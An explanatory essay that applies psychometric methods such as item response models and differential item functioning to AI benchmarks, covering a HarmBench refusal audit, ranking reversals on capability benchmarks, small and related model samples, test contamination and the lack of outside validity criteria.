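Correlations between AI benchmarks are based on total scores. Psychologists found many of the flaws in their tests by examining individual items, and a few researchers now do the same for AI benchmarks. This requires each model's result on every item, which leaderboards of total scores leave out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing this data should be a standard requirement, because it lets researchers check whether a benchmark measures one coherent capability or partly reflects formatting and questions that leaked into the training data.

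### A single refusal score

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages models' scores on several safety datasets. They asked whether any of the datasets measured a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four plausibly could, but three of those were saturated, with average pass rates of .92 to .94. Only HarmBench, at .67, still separated the models, so the audit used 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models graded each response, which counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

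The items are of three types. The 199 standard items are direct harmful requests, the 99 contextual items embed a harmful request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests for protected text. Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models with different numbers of traits to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They measured error by log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the actual result. The last column below converts log loss into a typical value of *p*.

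| Traits in the statistical model | Log loss | Typical *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One | .470 | .63 |
| One, allowing for passes by luck | .322 | .72 |
| Three, one for each item type | .258 | .77 |
| Seven, one for each kind of harm | .255 | .77 |

Predicting from the overall pass rate alone would give a typical *p* of about .53. The three-trait model beat both one-trait models, but the .470 exaggerates its advantage. An even simpler one-trait model, which assumed that every item separates AI models equally sharply, reached .330. The model that scored .470 includes this simpler one as a special case, so its poor result probably reflects a problem with the fitting. The fairer comparison is between .322 and .258.

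The copyright items differ most from the others. Their trait correlated .45 with the standard trait and .60 with the contextual one, while the standard and contextual traits correlated .79. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether a model memorized it. A model that never learned the text can pass without refusing anything, so these items may partly reward a lack of knowledge, as the WMDP benchmark does. Without the copyright items, separate standard and contextual traits still predicted better than one trait in every random split of the data, but only slightly (.278 against .293).

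A single score can still be meaningful when several traits predict answers better than one. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that two traits, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, predicted answers to MMLU better than one trait did, even though the two correlated .965. The size of the correlation matters more than whether a second trait improves prediction. The developers of the MSCEIT 2 expect the abilities within emotional intelligence to correlate between .60 and .95, and by that criterion the standard and contextual items could share a refusal score. The evidence for removing the copyright items is much stronger than the evidence for abandoning a refusal score.

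### Thirteen flagged items

If HarmBench measured only refusal, models from different developers with the same level of refusal should pass each item equally often. Stewart and colleagues tested this with differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal level and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method, with logistic regression as a check. To limit false alarms across hundreds of items, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and flagged an item only if its statistic was larger than every statistic in at least 95% of those sets.

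| Matching score | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 398 items | 13 | 17 |
| Items of the same type | 1 | 2 |
| Items about the same kind of harm | 2 | 5 |

Combining different behaviors in one matching score could produce this pattern. Suppose, to invent an example, that OpenAI's models are stricter about copyright and Anthropic's about direct harmful requests. Models from the two companies with the same total score will then differ on both types of item, and the analysis will flag items that behave like others of their type. If the analyst matches models on copyright items alone, the analysis will no longer flag those items.

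Stewart and colleagues do not claim that this explains the 13 flags. The score for each item type comes from the same items the analysis is testing, so matching models on that score can hide a real difference between developers. If one company trained its models specifically to withhold protected text, for example, their copyright scores would rise, and matching on those scores would hide the effect of the training. DIF analysis of human tests likewise misses a bias that all the items share. The judges are another possible cause, since one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, might grade some responses from OpenAI's models differently.

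The fact that only one item is still flagged is also weak evidence that the others are free of DIF. With groups of 21 and 11 models and a pass rate of .67, an item's DIF value has a standard error of roughly 1.9 on the Educational Testing Service (ETS) scale. An item tested alone would need a value of about 3.6 to differ significantly from zero, although ETS treats 1.5 as large.

Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The closed models had a much higher average score (.776 against .507), but they flagged no item, whichever score they used for matching. Two groups of models can differ greatly in how often they refuse even when the same items are relatively hard for both.

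### Scoring models on low-DIF items

Dropping flagged items from a human test usually changes total scores only a little. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined how a more drastic selection of items affects model rankings on five capability benchmarks. They used published item-level results to compare five families of models, such as those based on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

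They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using the models from one half, they measured how much each item favored some model families over others after adjusting for ability. They grouped the items by topic and difficulty, kept the half of each group with the smallest family differences, and weighted the kept items so that each group counted as much as before. They then scored the models from the other half on these low-DIF items and repeated the process with the halves swapped, so no model influenced the choice of items used to score it.

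The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs keep their order, was .900 to .948, and 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched places. But models on leaderboards are often less than one percentage point apart, and pairs that close switched far more often.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Difference, points |
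|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF items reversed almost half of the near ties, close to the share that ordering each pair at random would reverse.

The random column is a control, because any shorter test will reverse some close pairs by chance. For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets of items, and the table gives the median result. Each set had the same weights as the low-DIF set and the same number of items from each topic and difficulty group, but its items were chosen without regard to DIF.

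A rough calculation shows why the control is needed. Suppose two models get different results on 20% of the items. If they are scored on a random half of WinoGrande's 1,267 items, the gap between them typically shifts by about 1.3 points, enough to reverse a half-point lead about a third of the time. On a random half of MMLU's 14,042 items, the typical shift is about 0.4 points, and the lead reverses about 9% of the time. Without the control, WinoGrande's 33.8% would look like an effect of DIF. By the same arithmetic, a half-point lead on a benchmark as short as HarmBench would reverse about 41% of the time.

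Family differences explain only part of the excess reversals on the other four benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed order more often than under random selection, by about 10 points, so choosing low-DIF items must also change the test in some more general way. For pairs from different families, the excess was another 7 to 18 points higher. The excess also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability, and it fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points with a different statistical model.

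No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. Two language models labeled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched ones, and the labels showed no reliable difference between the two sets. Zheng and Yang therefore warn against treating the low-DIF score as the better one or using their results to justify removing items. An item that favors one family may measure something that family really does better. In practice, a lead of less than one point on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model is better than one from another family.

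### What a DIF test for capability would require

Both studies compared developers or model families, so neither tested whether items depend on general capability. An analyst could test this by splitting models into stronger and weaker groups using separate capability benchmarks, matching the groups on safety, and looking for safety items that one group still passes more often.

The test is only as good as the safety score used for matching. Suppose the log odds of passing an item rise by 1 for each unit of safety and by *c* for each unit of capability, while the matching score equals safety plus *k* times capability. If a strong and a weak model have equal matching scores and differ by δ in capability, the strong one must be *k*δ lower in safety. The difference in their log odds on the item is therefore

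$$c\delta-k\delta=(c-k)\,\delta$$

The analysis recovers *c*, the item's dependence on capability, only if *k* is zero. If *c* and *k* are both .5, the item appears to have no DIF. With *k* still at .5, an item that does not depend on capability (*c* = 0) would seem to favor the weaker model, like the purest item on the hypothetical test of social judgment. If δ is 2, its DIF value is 2.35 on the ETS scale, which counts as large.

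Nobody appears to have a safety measure for which *k* is known to be zero. A benchmark's own total score reflects whatever its items share, and a low correlation with capability does not guarantee that *k* is zero, because noise alone can lower the correlation.

Residualization doesn't solve the problem either. If stronger models really are safer on average, then among models with equal residual scores the stronger ones will still be safer, and fair items will appear to favor them.

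Newer statistical methods can select the anchor items, those assumed to be free of DIF, while they estimate everything else. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes methods that do this with a penalty that favors explanations in which few items have DIF. That is reasonable when a few items are faulty. But if every safety item depended on capability to a similar degree, the same penalty would lead researchers to conclude that stronger models are simply safer.

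A developer can change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone, which allows a solution that isn't possible with people. For example, researchers could run the same model with more and less time to reason and see which safety items it passes more often with more time. They would then not have to match different models on safety. But extra reasoning could also change what the model is willing to do, so they would still need evidence that its willingness stayed the same.

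### Few models, and many of them related

A typical human test has thousands of test takers and perhaps a hundred items, whereas safety benchmarks often have thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that a very long test leaves only a tiny measurement error in a single model's score, but that psychometric modeling needs many respondents. Scores can therefore be precise for each model and still reveal little about the benchmark's individual items.

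Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable the item estimates are. They divided their models into two halves, picked the 25 items that best separated the models in one half, and re-estimated those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When an item happens to divide a small group of models perfectly, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, so the highest estimates are often due to luck. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Without such a correction, test makers would be selecting items largely by chance.

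A capability DIF test would need more than the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a DIF value of 1.5 on one item with a pass rate of .67, an analyst needs about 175 models in each group, before correcting for the number of items tested.

Capability benchmarks sometimes have results from enough models for item analysis, but many of those models may be closely related. Zheng and Yang's data covered up to 5,000 models, and Paquin and Jain used 1,000 from a public leaderboard. Those 1,000 included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size. Most were modified versions of a few originals, so they were less independent of one another than the people in a typical psychological study.

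If what remains of an item's results after matching has a correlation of ρ between any two models from one developer, *n* of those models carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated ones. With ρ = .30, 21 models are worth only three. Whether this matters depends on the claim. For a statement about OpenAI's current models, their resemblance is part of what the analyst is describing. For a statement about capable models in general, it means that the sample is far smaller than it looks. Educational researchers face a similar problem with children from the same school and solve it by sampling many schools, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

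In a separate 2026 paper, Botter, who co-wrote the HarmBench audit, describes eight open problems in treating benchmarks as measurement systems. Stewart and colleagues cite that paper when they explain why they did not use more elaborate statistical models. They say nobody has established how well item estimates, anchor selection or margins of error hold up with small groups of related AI models. They add that their own simpler methods are also subject to these problems.

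Relatedness also affects what the general factor means. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that factor analysis suits people better than language models because human populations have no equivalent of the scaling laws that link a model's size to its performance. In language models, it tends to produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects size. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error influence benchmark scores. On a large public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did. Psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*, but researchers already know that size is one cause of general capability in language models, and they can measure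 it when developers publish it.

### New releases and training on the test

Developers of the most capable models often keep the models' size secret. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead, with data captured in July 2026 from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the main factor behind 12 benchmarks. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on the drop included zero. Newer models differ from older ones in training data, methods and usually safety training. An analyst who compares strong models with weak ones is therefore also comparing new models with old ones, and a flagged safety item might reflect a recent change in policy.

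Item statistics also go out of date. If two items have the same discrimination, one that 93% of models pass gives less than a third as much information as one that 67% pass, because information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The three saturated datasets in HELM Safety may still work well for weaker models. The items that are most informative today may not separate the next generation of models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge about their own shortened tests.

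Human test takers can study for a test, but a developer can train a model on the test itself, either deliberately or because the questions are on the internet. If only one company's models have been trained on an item, it will be unusually easy for them and show DIF, even though it measures the intended trait well in other companies' models. If every company's models have been trained on it, the item will show no DIF and may measure the trait poorly in all of them. Publishing a list of the items that load least on capability could therefore make those items useless within a few model releases.

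Training a model toward a refusal test is only partly cheating, because developers also make models safer by teaching them to refuse such requests. The refusals need to extend to requests the model has not seen. Researchers could check this by writing new items to the same specifications, keeping them private, and comparing pass rates. If a model passes 95% of the public items and 70% of equally difficult private ones, its public score overstates how well it refuses unseen requests. Psychologists have no equally direct check for integrity tests, because an applicant who has learned what employers want to hear can use that knowledge on any new question.

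### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Psychologists can compare test scores with school grades or supervisors' ratings. These criteria are flawed, but they come from outside the test. AI researchers mostly compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, and even then their methods can give conflicting results.

Zhu's study is a clear example. Four of its 12 benchmarks are "economic" ones that imitate paid professional work or tasks done with tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and tested whether these benchmarks measure something distinct, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.)

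In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The data did not support a second factor of any kind, because its eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance a factor accounts for) was only .91, and random data of the same size could produce 1.57. The predictive test left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, summarized either as a single average or as three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced prediction error by a small amount that was clearly above zero.

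The two tests differ because, with 96 configurations, a factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, while a small gain in prediction can be detectable if it is consistent. Using three factors improved the prediction of the other eight benchmarks as well as the economic ones, so the extra structure was not specifically economic. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted worse overall.

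A benchmark has incremental validity when it improves prediction beyond what the others provide, not when the others predict it well. If the other 11 could predict an economic benchmark perfectly, running it would add nothing. Zhu recognizes that showing what the four economic benchmarks add would require withholding all four together or finding an outside criterion. Likewise, a refusal benchmark could form its own factor without predicting harm in use, or predict harm slightly better than capability scores do without forming a factor.

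Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a full benchmark's scores with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The obvious criterion would be how often each model causes harm in use, but serious harm is probably rare. If one model caused it in one of every 100,000 conversations and another in two, researchers would need about 2.4 million conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to recognize the harm and allow for differences in who uses each model and for what. Popular models handle enough conversations, but their developers hold the records. Outside researchers would therefore depend on developers for evidence about the developers' own products, as psychologists have often depended on the publishers of integrity tests.
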